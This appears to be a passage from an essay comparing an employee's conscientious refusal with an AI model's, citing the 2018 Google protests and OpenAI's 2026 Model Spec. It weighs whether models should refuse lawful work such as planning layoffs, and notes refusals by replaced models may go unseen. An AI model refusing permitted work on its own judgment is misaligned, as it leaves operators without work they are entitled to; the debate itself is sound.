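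Company rules also cover less than an employee's conscience does. Most of Google's protesters in 2018 objected to a lawful contract with their own government. A model that follows instructions within the law might well have done that work, and it would probably not refuse to plan layoffs or a pay cut. Developers could train models to refuse more, but they would be making political choices for every organization that uses the models. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026) bases its rules on faithfulness to human intent, within limits that OpenAI sets.

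An employee who loses her job over a refusal still knows what the firm asked her to do, and she can tell a court, a regulator or her next employer. When a firm replaces a model that refused, outsiders will learn about the refusal only if someone kept the records and is willing and able to share them.
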